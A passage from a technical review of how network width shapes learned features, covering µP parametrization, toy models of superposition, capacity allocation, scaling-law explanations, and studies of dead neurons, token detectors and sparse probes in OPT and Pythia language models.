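The 2026 follow-up partly tests the idea that width serves rare features by measuring the ranks separately for common and rare tokens. Thirty token types make up a third of the training text, 1,215 make up the next third, and 49,059 make up the rest. With Muon, the hard-rank exponents for these three groups were 0.59, 0.93 and 1.02, so the number of dominant directions grew faster with width for rarer tokens. With AdamW, they were 0.26, 0.24 and 0.44. The AdamW fits are loose, each width had only one training run, and after 12,000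 steps the three exponents were all between 0.13 and 0.18. The pattern fits this idea, but rare tokens are not the same as rare features.

Neither rank describes individual units. A rotation can turn monosemantic neurons into mixed ones, as in the earlier example of French and code, but it leaves the eigenvalues and therefore both ranks unchanged. A soft rank of 1,257 in a layer of 6,144 neurons also doesn't mean that the other 4,887 are redundant. A four-neuron layer with the eigenvalues from the earlier example, 7, 1, 1 and 1, has a soft rank of 2.6, yet none of its neurons is a weighted sum of the others. Only ablation could show whether a model needs its weak directions, and Jha and Reagen leave that question open.

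### Keeping feature learning constant

The effects of width also depend on the parametrization, the rule for adjusting the initial weights and the learning rate as a network gets wider. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* explains that one can always choose constants that make two parametrizations agree at a given width, but the two then diverge at other widths.

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, give a short derivation of why the rule matters. Take a network with N neurons in each hidden layer and write its output as

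output = (α/√N) × Σ (weight × activation),

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. For the output to learn at the same speed whatever α is, the learning rate has to be proportional to 1/α². Training then shifts the input to each hidden neuron at a rate proportional to

(1/α²) × (α/√N) = 1/(α√N).

The standard parametrization sets α to 1, so the neurons in a network 100 times as wide shift a tenth as fast. In the limit of infinite width, they keep the random features they started with, and the network learns only how to combine them. The maximal update parametrization, or µP, sets α to 1/√N. This cancels the effect of width, so the neurons learn features at the same rate at every width.

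The cancellation is approximate in practice. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) points out that µP relies on an assumption about how the alignment of weights and updates with the data changes with width. If the assumption fails, the rate of feature learning still changes with width.

This complicates the comparison of optimizers above. In the 2026 experiments, the learning rates for Muon and Dion included a correction for the shape of each weight matrix, while AdamW used one learning rate at every width. Some of the gap between their exponents may therefore come from parametrization. The experimenters tried other learning rates for AdamW without closing the gap, but they didn't test changing the rate with width.

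### Where narrow and wide networks agree

Vyas and colleagues trained image networks and transformers at many widths under µP, mostly showing each example once, as in language-model training. They widened the transformers' residual stream and feed-forward layers together and kept the number of heads fixed. The table gives the width at which a network nearly matched the widest ones.

| Training data | Width needed | Length of training |
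|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | 128 | one pass |
| ImageNet | about 512 | four passes, with altered images |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | about 4,000 | one pass |

As width grew, networks converged on the same average loss and the same scores for the right answer on individual test examples. They also converged on the same distribution of inputs to the neurons in a layer, the same similarities between pairs of examples, and nearly the same attention patterns.

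This consistency depended on µP. With the standard parametrization and one learning rate for all widths, the widest transformers failed to learn because the rate was too high for them. An experimenter could easily mistake this failure for an effect of width itself. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) also finds that, in a simplified model, µP networks approach their infinite-width limit faster than standard ones, though the choice of loss function may explain some of the difference.

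The theory behind the infinite-width limit predicts that each neuron in a layer behaves like an independent draw from one distribution. A wider layer would therefore have the same kinds of neuron in the same proportions, and every group would grow in proportion to width, with an exponent of 1. Groups that grow at different rates, like those Dravid and colleagues measured, would suggest that the networks have not reached the limit. The experiments don't test this prediction neuron by neuron, since two layers can have matching distributions and similarities even if no neuron in one has a counterpart in the other.

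The limit also helps to interpret the ranks. The similarities between examples determine the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, up to a common scale, so both ranks must stop growing once the similarities stop changing with width. If the strong directions have settled and the weak ones have not, the hard rank should level off while the soft rank keeps rising. On this reading, a flat hard rank means that the narrower model already represented the main directions, and it is no evidence that the weaker ones are waste. The two studies match only loosely, because Jha and Reagen widened only the feed-forward layers.

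### Where they diverge

On ImageNet and the text dataset WikiText-103, networks of different widths had the same loss early in training, but the narrower ones later had higher loss. The wider a network was, the longer it matched the widest network's loss. WikiText-103 contains only about 100 million words, so the width of 4,000 that was sufficient there may be too small for current language models, which train for far longer.

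Vyas and colleagues separated two causes of the shortfall. A narrow network's predictions depend more on its random starting weights, and averaging the outputs of several networks removes this noise. Most of the shortfall remained after averaging, and one wide network did better than a group of narrow ones. A group of narrow networks is in effect a wide network whose neurons sit in separate blocks that never interact. If a wide network's extra neurons only duplicated a narrow network's work and averaged out its errors, the group should have done as well as the single wide network.

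With repeated passes over a small dataset, training losses no longer converged as the networks got wider. When half the labels were wrong, some groups of narrow networks did better on new images than groups of wider ones. Language models of different widths are therefore more likely to behave alike than classifiers that memorize their training set.

To find what narrow networks fail to learn, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, trained four-layer LLaMA-style models under µP at widths of up to 2,048. They split each update of a weight matrix into directions and ranked these by their effect on the loss. With the Adam optimizer, the top 60 directions produced most of the improvement, and nearly the same amount at every width. Wider models did better because of the remaining directions, especially late in training. The benefit of width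 also lay in the weaker directions in Jha and Reagen's work, though they counted directions in the activations rather than in changes to the weights. With the Muon optimizer, only about the top ten directions behaved alike across widths.

Ghosh and colleagues proposed that the stable top directions explain why a learning rate tuned on a narrow model often works on a wide one. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) shows that concentration in a few directions is not enough on its own to explain this transfer, because such concentration can occur whether the best learning rate settles quickly or slowly.

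Ghosh and colleagues investigated the role of the weaker directions by working out which directions reduced the error on each image in a two-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The images that relied most on the top direction were plain pictures of aeroplanes. Those that relied on weaker directions were visually complex, and the network did not learn them well. The set of easy images was more consistent across networks with different widths and random seeds than the set of hard images. If language models behave the same way, findings from a narrow model should carry over best for common, simple patterns.

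Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, found a related difference using the tangent kernel, which describes how a network's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. Early in training, LLaMA-style models of every size learned mainly from the kernel's strong directions, then moved on to weaker ones. Small models levelled off, while larger models continued into even weaker directions. These models did not differ only in width. However, the same ordering by size appeared in image transformers trained under µP, so it does not seem to come from wider networks learning features at a different rate.

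## Toy models in which features compete for a limited number of dimensions

Wider language models seem to improve most on rare and difficult patterns, but researchers have no complete list of a language model's features, so they cannot directly check which ones the extra width is used to represent. In a toy model, they choose the features and how often each one occurs. They can then train the same tiny network at many widths and see which features it represents at each width.

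### Keeping, sharing and dropping features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the toy model that most later work adapts. It compresses a list of n feature values into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct the list:

```
h  = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)
```

Here x is the list of feature values, h is the hidden layer of width m, x′ is the reconstruction and b is a set of constants called biases. Each column of W is the direction the model uses for one feature. The column's length is near 1 if the model represents the feature and near 0 if it does not. Each feature is zero on most inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, each weighted by its feature's importance.

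Without the ReLU, the best strategy is to give each of the m most important features its own dimension and drop the rest. Fitting in more features by letting their directions overlap never lowers the loss, because the interference adds at least as much error as representing the extra features removes. The ReLU changes this by removing negative interference, and a negative bias can remove small positive interference as well.

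The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The model can keep one feature and always guess the average value of the other. It can also point the two features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is present, the sign of h identifies it and the model reconstructs its value perfectly. Errors occur only when both are present. For two equally important, independent features that are each present in a fraction p of inputs, the average losses are

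dropping one feature: p/3 − p²/4

sharing the dimension: p²/3

| How often each feature is present | Loss from dropping one | Loss from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% of inputs | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better once p falls below 4/7, or about 57%. A trained model can adjust its biases and lengths a little further, so the exact threshold may differ. But when features are rare, dropping one adds loss in proportion to how often it occurs, while sharing adds loss in proportion to how often two occur together, which is far less often.

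Importance determines which features share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained models to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the model gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When features were absent from 80% of inputs, the model represented the top four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. The model changed sharply from one arrangement to the next.

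In another experiment, a model had 30 dimensions to represent 400 equally important features. As long as features greatly outnumbered dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the model learned. The model used the extra dimensions for features it had previously dropped, and the existing ones stayed as crowded as before.

The hidden layer in these experiments has no ReLU, so nothing ties features to individual neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. If features don't share neurons, each needs two, one for positive values and one for negative. When the features were common, every neuron was monosemantic. When each feature was present 3% of the time, a few neurons became highly polysemantic and handled the least important features. At 0.1%, all neurons were highly polysemantic.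 Between these two levels, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. The inputs that activate such a neuron most would not reveal the features with small weights.

### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions as a budget. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

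capacity of feature i = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity is a fraction. The numerator reflects the length of the feature's direction, and the denominator adds its overlap with every other feature. A feature with a dimension to itself has a capacity of 1, each member of an opposite pair has ½, each corner of a pentagon has ⅖, and a feature the model drops has 0. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

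The loss is lowest when moving capacity from one feature to another wouldn't reduce it. Features that share dimensions must therefore all benefit equally from a little more capacity. A feature might benefit more than these even as its capacity reaches 1, but it can't use more than one dimension. A feature with no capacity would benefit less from gaining some.

Scherlis and colleagues solved this problem exactly for a network that squares its hidden values instead of applying a ReLU. The solution depends on kurtosis, k, which is high when most of a feature's variance comes from rare, large values. A feature gets a full dimension if its importance is above a threshold λ and shares dimensions if its importance is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ. The network drops anything less important. For a feature that equals +a or −a equally often in a fraction q of inputs and is otherwise zero, k is 1/q. Such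 features share dimensions when their importance is between λ/4.5 and λ at q = 10%, and between about λ/50 and λ at q = 1%. If k is 3 or less, features don't share dimensions.

The solution also predicts what happens as a layer gets wider. These are the capacities for four features with importances of 8, 4, 2 and 1 and a kurtosis of 9:

| Dimensions | Importance 8 | Importance 4 | Importance 2 | Importance 1 |
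|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each added dimension gives one more feature its own dimension and moves the sharing to features further down the list. Two features share a dimension at every width until there are as many dimensions as features, so a wider layer can have more features with their own dimension and just as many that share. Dravid and colleagues use a related allocation model to explain neurons that recur across separately trained models.

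### Sharing by chance

Features can also share neurons in a layer that has more neurons than features. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, describes a proof by Lecomte and colleagues (2023) that random starting weights can lead to such polysemantic neurons even in this case. Two features may happen to start with strong weights to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen both weights.

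A simple count shows roughly how fast such collisions disappear with width. If each of n features is assigned to one of m neurons at random, any two features share a neuron with probability 1/m, so the expected number of colliding pairs is n(n − 1)/2m. For 100 features, that is about 50 pairs with 100 neurons, 5 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. Doubling the width halves the expected number of collisions, but separating 100 features reliably still takes thousands of neurons. If the number of features grows in proportion to the width, so does the expected number of collisions.

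Initialization can also reduce how often features share neurons. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that when models started with negative biases, many neurons became monosemantic with no increase in loss, even when there were fewer neurons than features. Models with more neurons had more monosemantic ones, but the fraction of neurons that were monosemantic peaked when there were as many neurons as features. In the largest models, monosemantic neurons kept appearing after the loss had levelled off, perhaps because the models were still learning features too rare to affect it much.

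### How overlap shrinks with width

When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the exact shapes their directions form matter less than the average overlap between directions. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if they coincide. If both directions are random, we can choose axes so that the first axis lies along one of them, and the overlap is then the other direction's first coordinate. In m dimensions, the squares of that direction's coordinates add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square has the same average, and the mean squared overlap is 1/m. That is 0.01 in 100 dimensions and 0.001 in 1,000.

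When directions far outnumber dimensions, arranging them carefully gives only slightly less overlap than choosing them at random. For v directions in m dimensions, the lowest possible mean squared overlap is (v − m) / (m(v − 1)). With 10,000 directions in 100 dimensions, this minimum is 0.0099, compared with 0.01 for random directions.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used this result to explain why the loss of language models falls so regularly with size. They trained a version of the toy model in which some features occur more often than others, and varied the weight decay to control how many features the model represented. Under weak superposition, the model represents roughly the m most frequent features and drops the rest, while under strong superposition it represents all of them with overlapping directions.

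Under weak superposition, the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features the model drops. If the i-th most frequent feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, where α is greater than 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α − 1), where m is the model's width. With α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

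Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. When feature j is present, the output for feature i gains an error equal to the overlap of their directions, and the loss counts the square of that error. These squared overlaps shrink as 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the loss. Liu and colleagues found this scaling with three very different frequency patterns, except when the frequencies were very skewed, with α above about 1.5. Rare features with large overlaps then accounted for most of the loss, which fell faster, roughly as 1/m^(2(α − 1)).

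They compared these predictions with four families of open language models, GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used the final weight matrix, which has one row per token, for the directions. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted

loss = C / m^b + a constant

where the constant covers everything that does not depend on model size, such as the uncertainty of language itself. The exponent b was 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would then remove about 47% of the size-dependent loss, close to the predicted 50%.

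The match is suggestive, but it could have other explanations. Unrelated random rows would also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so that result shows only that the rows are well spread out. The larger models are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in the layers contributes to the loss as well. They suggest that both contributions may fall at similar rates if designers balance depth against width.

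### From some features to all of them

Liu and colleagues used weight decay to switch between weak and strong superposition. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) show that increasing width alone can take the toy model from representing some features to representing all of them. Their main experiment used 10,000 equally frequent and equally important features, with about 50 present in each input.

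In narrow models, the features split into two groups even though nothing distinguished them in the data. One group had directions of substantial length, and the others had almost none. The represented group grew with width until, at a critical width, it included every feature. That width grows in proportion to

E × ln(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number present at once. Here the formula gives 50 × ln(200), or about 265, up to a constant factor. The total number of features has little influence, since ten times as many would raise the figure only to about 380. The number of features present at once matters much more, because those are the ones that interfere.

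The critical width is roughly the width at which interference from representing a feature adds as much to the loss as dropping the feature would. Below this width, most of the loss comes from dropped features and falls slowly as the model widens, while above it the loss comes from interference and falls approximately as 1/m, where m is the width. When some features were more frequent than others, the model represented the frequent ones first and needed a greater width to represent all the features.

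Models represented more than one feature per dimension at every width, so superposition was present on both sides of the transition. The number of represented features per dimension peaked around the critical width. Widening a model can therefore increase crowding while there are still dropped features to add, and reduce it once all features are represented. With all 10,000 features represented, there are ten per dimension at a width of 1,000 and two at a width of 5,000.

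There is some evidence of a similar threshold in language models. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow models to imitate a language model. Below a critical width that followed the same formula, the narrow models' loss stopped improving because they dropped features.

### Which features a wider model adds

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, posted in May 2026, consider a network that learns several tasks at once. Each task has its own features, and each feature has a strength, which is the amount of the task's error that it removes. They prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the largest values of

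frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Suppose a common task makes up 85% of the data and a rare one 15%, and each task has three features with strengths of 1, ¼ and ⅑.

| Feature | Frequency × strength | Width at which the network adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.850 | 1 |
| Common task, second | 0.213 | 2 |
| Rare task, first | 0.150 | 3 |
| Common task, third | 0.094 | 4 |
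| Rare task, second | 0.038 | 5 |
| Rare task, third | 0.017 | 6 |

A network of width 2 represents only features of the common task. Increasing the width to 3 adds the rare task's first feature, which cuts that task's error by 73% and leaves the common task's error unchanged. The narrower network could represent the rare feature, but using the dimension for the common task reduces overall error more. If the rare task made up a little over 20% of the data, its first feature would displace the common task's second one at width 2. Changing the data can therefore have the same effect as widening the network, and Huang and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be cheaper.

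Their network is linear, so it has no superposition. In this example, each feature it keeps has its own dimension, and the others have none. The result describes which features a wider network covers, but it doesn't predict how much they will overlap in a network that lets features share dimensions.

The rule describes the best final state, but training also has to reach it. Training on a task changes the weights only to the extent that the network still makes errors on that task. A narrow network always makes some errors on the common tasks, so training on them keeps changing the weights and overwrites whatever the network has just learned about a rare task. A wide network nearly solves the common tasks, so training on them changes the weights only slightly, and what the network learns from one exposure to the rare task can last until the next.

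To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for many training steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. With gaps of 1,280 steps, the narrow networks learned the rare task after each exposure and forgot it before the next. The wide networks retained more between exposures and improved with each one.

They repeated the experiment with OLMo, an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models had 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The experimenters inserted examples of one of two artificial tasks into this text, using 100 arbitrary tokens as the items. In one task, the model had to learn a hidden order of the tokens and identify which of two came first. The other was modular addition, in which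 sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each task had 10,000 examples, and the experimenters kept half for testing, so a model that only memorized its training examples would do badly on the test. The frequency of task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

Larger models learned tasks that were too infrequent for smaller ones to learn. In modular addition, only the larger models generalized to the test examples, and only when the task was frequent enough. Larger models also represented more of the features needed for each task. The models learned the task less well when the same number of comparison examples came in bigger, less frequent groups.

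The training updates support the interference explanation. Huang and colleagues measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the comparison task, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For the neurons most involved in the task, the average was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly 0 (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. Ordinary text therefore changed the small model's task neurons erratically but had little effect on the large model's.

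All the models except the smallest had 16 layers, so the comparison from 20 million to 4 billion parameters reflects width much more than depth, although the number of attention heads also rose. The study's main limitation is that it covers only two artificial tasks. Huang and colleagues did not test larger models or models trained for an unusually long time.

### Whether scale relieves superposition

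Researchers disagree about what happens to superposition in larger models. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that AI companies release small versions of their biggest models for outsiders to study, partly because "larger models gradually give each feature its own direction" while the directions stay stable across sizes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition persists, because language contains a long tail of useful concepts and a larger model represents more of them. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, mentions the stronger hypothesis that superposition is more severe in larger models.

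Upadhyay and colleagues cite the toy models of Elhage and colleagues in support of their claim, but those experiments don't establish it. The sharp transitions came from changing how rare or important the features were, and doubling the width left the number of features per dimension unchanged. Elhage and colleagues listed as an open question whether enough scale would remove superposition. One of their working definitions describes a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition assumes that superposition eventually ends, which may have encouraged the more optimistic reading.

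The capacity calculation of Scherlis and colleagues and the experiments of Guo and colleagues both imply that enough width relieves crowding if the list of features stays fixed. But crowding can continue at any size if a wider model keeps adding features. It may do so by learning rarer features, as in the work of Huang and colleagues, or by splitting one neuron's broad feature into several narrower ones.

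The answer also depends on what is measured. The table below starts with 10,000 features in 500 dimensions, then widens the layer to 5,000 dimensions, first with the same 10,000 features and then with 100,000. The overlap is the lowest possible average, and the last column multiplies it by 50, the number of features present at once, as a rough measure of the interference on a typical input.

| Width | Features | Features per dimension | Mean squared overlap | Interference |
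|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10,000 | 20 | 0.0019 | 0.095 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 20 | 0.00019 | 0.0095 |

In the last row, the layer has as many features per dimension as the narrow one but a tenth of the interference. Superposition by that measure could therefore persist in large models while doing less harm. Interference would stay the same only if the number of features present at once also grew tenfold.

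Evidence from language models is consistent with crowding that persists as models widen, but it can't settle how many features there are. The overlaps that Liu and colleagues measured fell with width, although even their widest models had more tokens than dimensions. Because the vocabulary is fixed, widening a model always reduces the number of tokens per dimension. With 50,000 tokens, the ratio falls from about 98 at a width of 512 to about 10 at a width of 5,120. If crowding is measured by token counts, scale will therefore always appear to relieve it, whatever happens to the model's other features.

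*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* instead relies on sparse autoencoders, additional networks that researchers train to break a model's activations into a long list of candidate features. Larger models need longer lists. This is weak evidence that they have more features because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several entries and still score well. The toy models give less support to Singh's stronger hypothesis. Features per dimension can rise with width below the critical width, but the average overlap between pairs of features falls.

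### What the toy models leave out

Most of these models assume that features occur independently, but real features do not. Elhage and colleagues found that features that tend to occur together usually get directions at right angles, while features that rarely occur together are more likely to share dimensions. A language model could therefore have heavy superposition overall but very little among the features of a single text. Interference would then be less harmful than an average over all pairs of features suggests.

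The toy models also have a single narrow layer, and Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* that overlaps in one such layer don't directly describe how a deep network responds to its input. With a fixed number of parameters, a wider model also has to be shallower. Sun, Yang and colleagues trained small language models of 152 shapes and sizes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters, and found that the best depth increased roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.46, so reducing overlap is only one use for extra parameters.

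Most of the toy models only store features and read them back, whereas a layer in a real network also has to compute new ones. Shi and colleagues describe a theoretical result that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a fixed-depth network needs more width to compute every task than a layer needs to store the answers. The required width also depends on how the next layer reads the features. To recover every possible combination of k features present at once, a single linear map needs a width close to k², while slower methods that search for the sparsest explanation can succeed with a width proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 50 features out of 10,000, the linear map needs roughly 2,500 dimensions and the slower methods need a few hundred. A width that can represent every feature in the toy model may therefore be far too small for a layer that has to use them.

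## Neuron roles in language models from 70 million to 123 billion parameters

The toy models predict that wider layers represent rarer features and give more of the important features their own neurons. Researchers have looked for these changes in real language models by counting how often each neuron activates, searching for the neurons that best detect a chosen feature, and switching neurons off to see which texts or tasks the model handles worse.

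### Neurons that never activate

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied the OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded whether each neuron activated on each of more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, parliamentary debates, medical abstracts, mathematics problems and program code. They called a neuron dead if it never activated.

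In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their other neurons activated less often. The dead neurons were all in roughly the first half of the network. Later layers are just as wide as early ones, so width alone doesn't explain the dead neurons. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly represent shallow features such as particular words, which are limited in number, whereas later layers represent finer shades of meaning, which outnumber the neurons in a model of any size.

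A large model's layer can have a high share of dead neurons and still have more active neurons than a small model's layer. Each feed-forward layer of the 66B model has 36,864 neurons, so about 11,000 would be active even if 70% were dead. A feed-forward layer of the 125M model has only 3,072 neurons.

The 350M model did not fit the trend, as it had no dead neurons. It is also the only one of these models that normalizes the vector after each layer instead of before. The same design choice changed the rank exponents in Jha and Reagen's experiments, so it seems to affect how networks use their neurons more generally.

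### Dead or very rarely active

A neuron that stays off for 20 million tokens may never activate, or it may detect a pattern too rare to appear in the sample. The table shows how easily a sample of this size could miss a rare pattern, assuming independent occurrences. The last column gives the expected number of occurrences in OPT's training text of about 180 billion tokens.

| The pattern occurs once in | Chance that the sample contains none | Occurrences in the training text |
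|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 2% | 36,000 |
| 20 million tokens | 37% | 9,000 |
| 100 million tokens | 82% | 1,800 |
| 1 billion tokens | 98% | 180 |

A neuron could therefore have activated thousands of times during training and still look dead in the survey. Real patterns also tend to cluster, which makes them even easier to miss. For example, a rare surname may appear fifty times in one document and nowhere else.

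A neuron that never activates is redundant and can be pruned, since removing it changes nothing on any input. It is also hard to revive through training, because a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every example gets no gradient from the training data. A neuron reserved for a rare pattern looks prunable on ordinary text, but the model may need it when the pattern occurs.

Voita and colleagues argue that if dead neurons respond to rare patterns, this would support their explanation, since these would be further cases of neurons dedicated to particular features. That is reasonable for neurons that eventually activate, but it doesn't establish how many do. If most of the dead neurons never activate on any text, much of the added width in those layers is unused. A much larger sample would help distinguish neurons that rarely activate from those that never do.

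Later work shows that scale does not always produce dead neurons. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, checked the first, middle and last layers of several models. In the first layer, 23% of neurons were dead in OPT-6.7B and 22% in Microsoft's Phi-2, but almost none were dead in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B or two Qwen2.5 models. The middle and last layers of every model had almost no dead neurons. Singh and Sajjad suspect that the activation function explains the difference. Llama, Mistral and Qwen use SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that rarely outputs exactly zero.

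Part of the difference may come from the test for dead neurons, which is much stricter for SiLU than for ReLU. In OPT, which uses ReLU, a neuron counts as dead if its input never rises above zero. For models without ReLU, Singh and Sajjad counted a neuron as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. A SiLU neuron meets that test only if its input stays below about −3.5 or very close to zero. For GELU, which Phi-2 uses, the corresponding threshold is about −1.5.

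Researchers can also deliberately make neurons inactive through training. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes language models trained with a penalty on neuron activity. At the recommended setting, more than 30% of neurons stayed off for a whole training step of about a million tokens, with no evident loss in performance on later tasks. This sample is one-twentieth the size of the one for OPT, so it would miss even more of the rare patterns that activate some neurons.

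Large models can also do without many neurons on any given token, even if no neuron is dead. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept the strongest activations in each feed-forward layer, set the rest to zero, and measured the largest share of zeros at which a model kept at least 99% of its accuracy. In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, this share tended to rise with model size, though it also varied between tasks. Because the silenced neurons change from token to token, a model may need only a small fraction of its neurons for each token but nearly all of them over a long text.

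### Neurons that detect single tokens

Among the active neurons in the first half of each OPT model, Voita and colleagues looked for token detectors, which activate for a few particular tokens whatever comes before them. A neuron had to pass three checks:

1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
2. Of those tokens, only the ones that activate it at least 95% of the time count as detected.
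3. The detected tokens together still account for at least 95% of its activations.

A neuron that responds to "weather" only after "the" would not count as a detector for that word, because it would stay off for many occurrences of "weather". Most detectors cover several forms of one word. For example, one neuron in the 66B model detects "weather" with or without a capital letter and with or without a space in front.

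Larger models had more token detectors. The 66B model had 5,351, which together covered more than 10,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Still, only about one in 440 of its roughly 2.4 million feed-forward neurons was a token detector. The strict checks excluded neurons that respond to a token only in certain contexts, and such neurons may be far more common.

No layer of the 66B model had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, and each layer mostly covered tokens that earlier layers had not. The large model's extra detectors therefore mostly extended its coverage instead of duplicating other detectors. The same was true of detectors for three-token sequences, and the number of sequences covered jumped at 30 billion parameters.

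The token's identity is already in the vector that enters the first layer, and token detectors appear to work partly by removing it. For more than 80% of them, the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream points away from the tokens that activate it. A detector for "school" raises the scores of "district", "girl" and "boy" as possible next words and lowers the score of "school". This helps turn a representation of the current token into a prediction of the next one.

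### The fading of explicit position neurons

Some OPT neurons activate according to a token's position in the text, largely regardless of its content. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring how much information a token's position gives about whether the neuron is active. In models smaller than 6.7 billion parameters, the most common kind switches on and off in regular bands of positions. The second layer of the 125M model has ten of these neurons, with their bands shifted relative to one another. Together they cover every position, and none is redundant even though their patterns look alike.

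The larger models have no such banded neurons. Their position neurons follow looser patterns. For example, a neuron may always be off in one range of positions and only sometimes on elsewhere. Voita and colleagues suggest that stronger models rely less on absolute position and more on something meaningful in the text.

Some of the difference between model sizes may also come from the number of training steps. A 125M model that the researchers trained themselves had no banded neurons after 50,000 or 150,000 steps but had them after 300,000. The larger OPT models process more text per step, so they take fewer steps to get through the same amount. The survey can't separate the effect of fewer steps from the effect of scale.

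### Finding a feature's neurons with a sparse probe

Counting how often a neuron activates usually doesn't reveal what it represents. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead started from more than 100 features, including languages, parts of speech and people's occupations, and tested them in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They used sparse probes, which are classifiers that can use at most k neurons. To look for French, for example, they averaged each neuron's activation over each text and kept the neurons whose averages differed most between French and other texts. They trained a probe on these neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, and retrained it on the rest, repeating this from k = 256 down to k = 1. If the probe still works well with one neuron, that neuron carries nearly all the information needed to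 recognize the feature, whereas if it needs fifty, the information is spread across many neurons.

They scored each probe on new text with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of texts the probe labels French that really are French) and recall (the share of French texts it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A neuron that picks out all 100 French texts in a collection but also 100 others has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67.

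On average, features became concentrated in fewer neurons as the models grew. This was true of programming languages and facts about people, but parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some very simple text features, such as capitalization or spacing, were most concentrated in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the first two patterns with the idea that models learn features roughly in order of usefulness, which the toy models also support. Even the smallest model learns the parts of speech, so scale adds little there, while less useful features get a neuron only in a bigger model. Some of the improvement in the best single neuron could also come from the probe having more neurons to choose from, since Pythia 6.9B has 524,288 and Pythia 70M has 12,288.

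Compound words show why a feature can remain spread across several neurons. In Pythia 1B, three early neurons respond to "social security", but each also responds to many unrelated phrases. Their summed activity separates "social security" almost perfectly from all the other word combinations tested. Two-word phrases can share neurons because only one can end at any given token. The weights suggest that the first quarter of the layers uses much more superposition than the rest.

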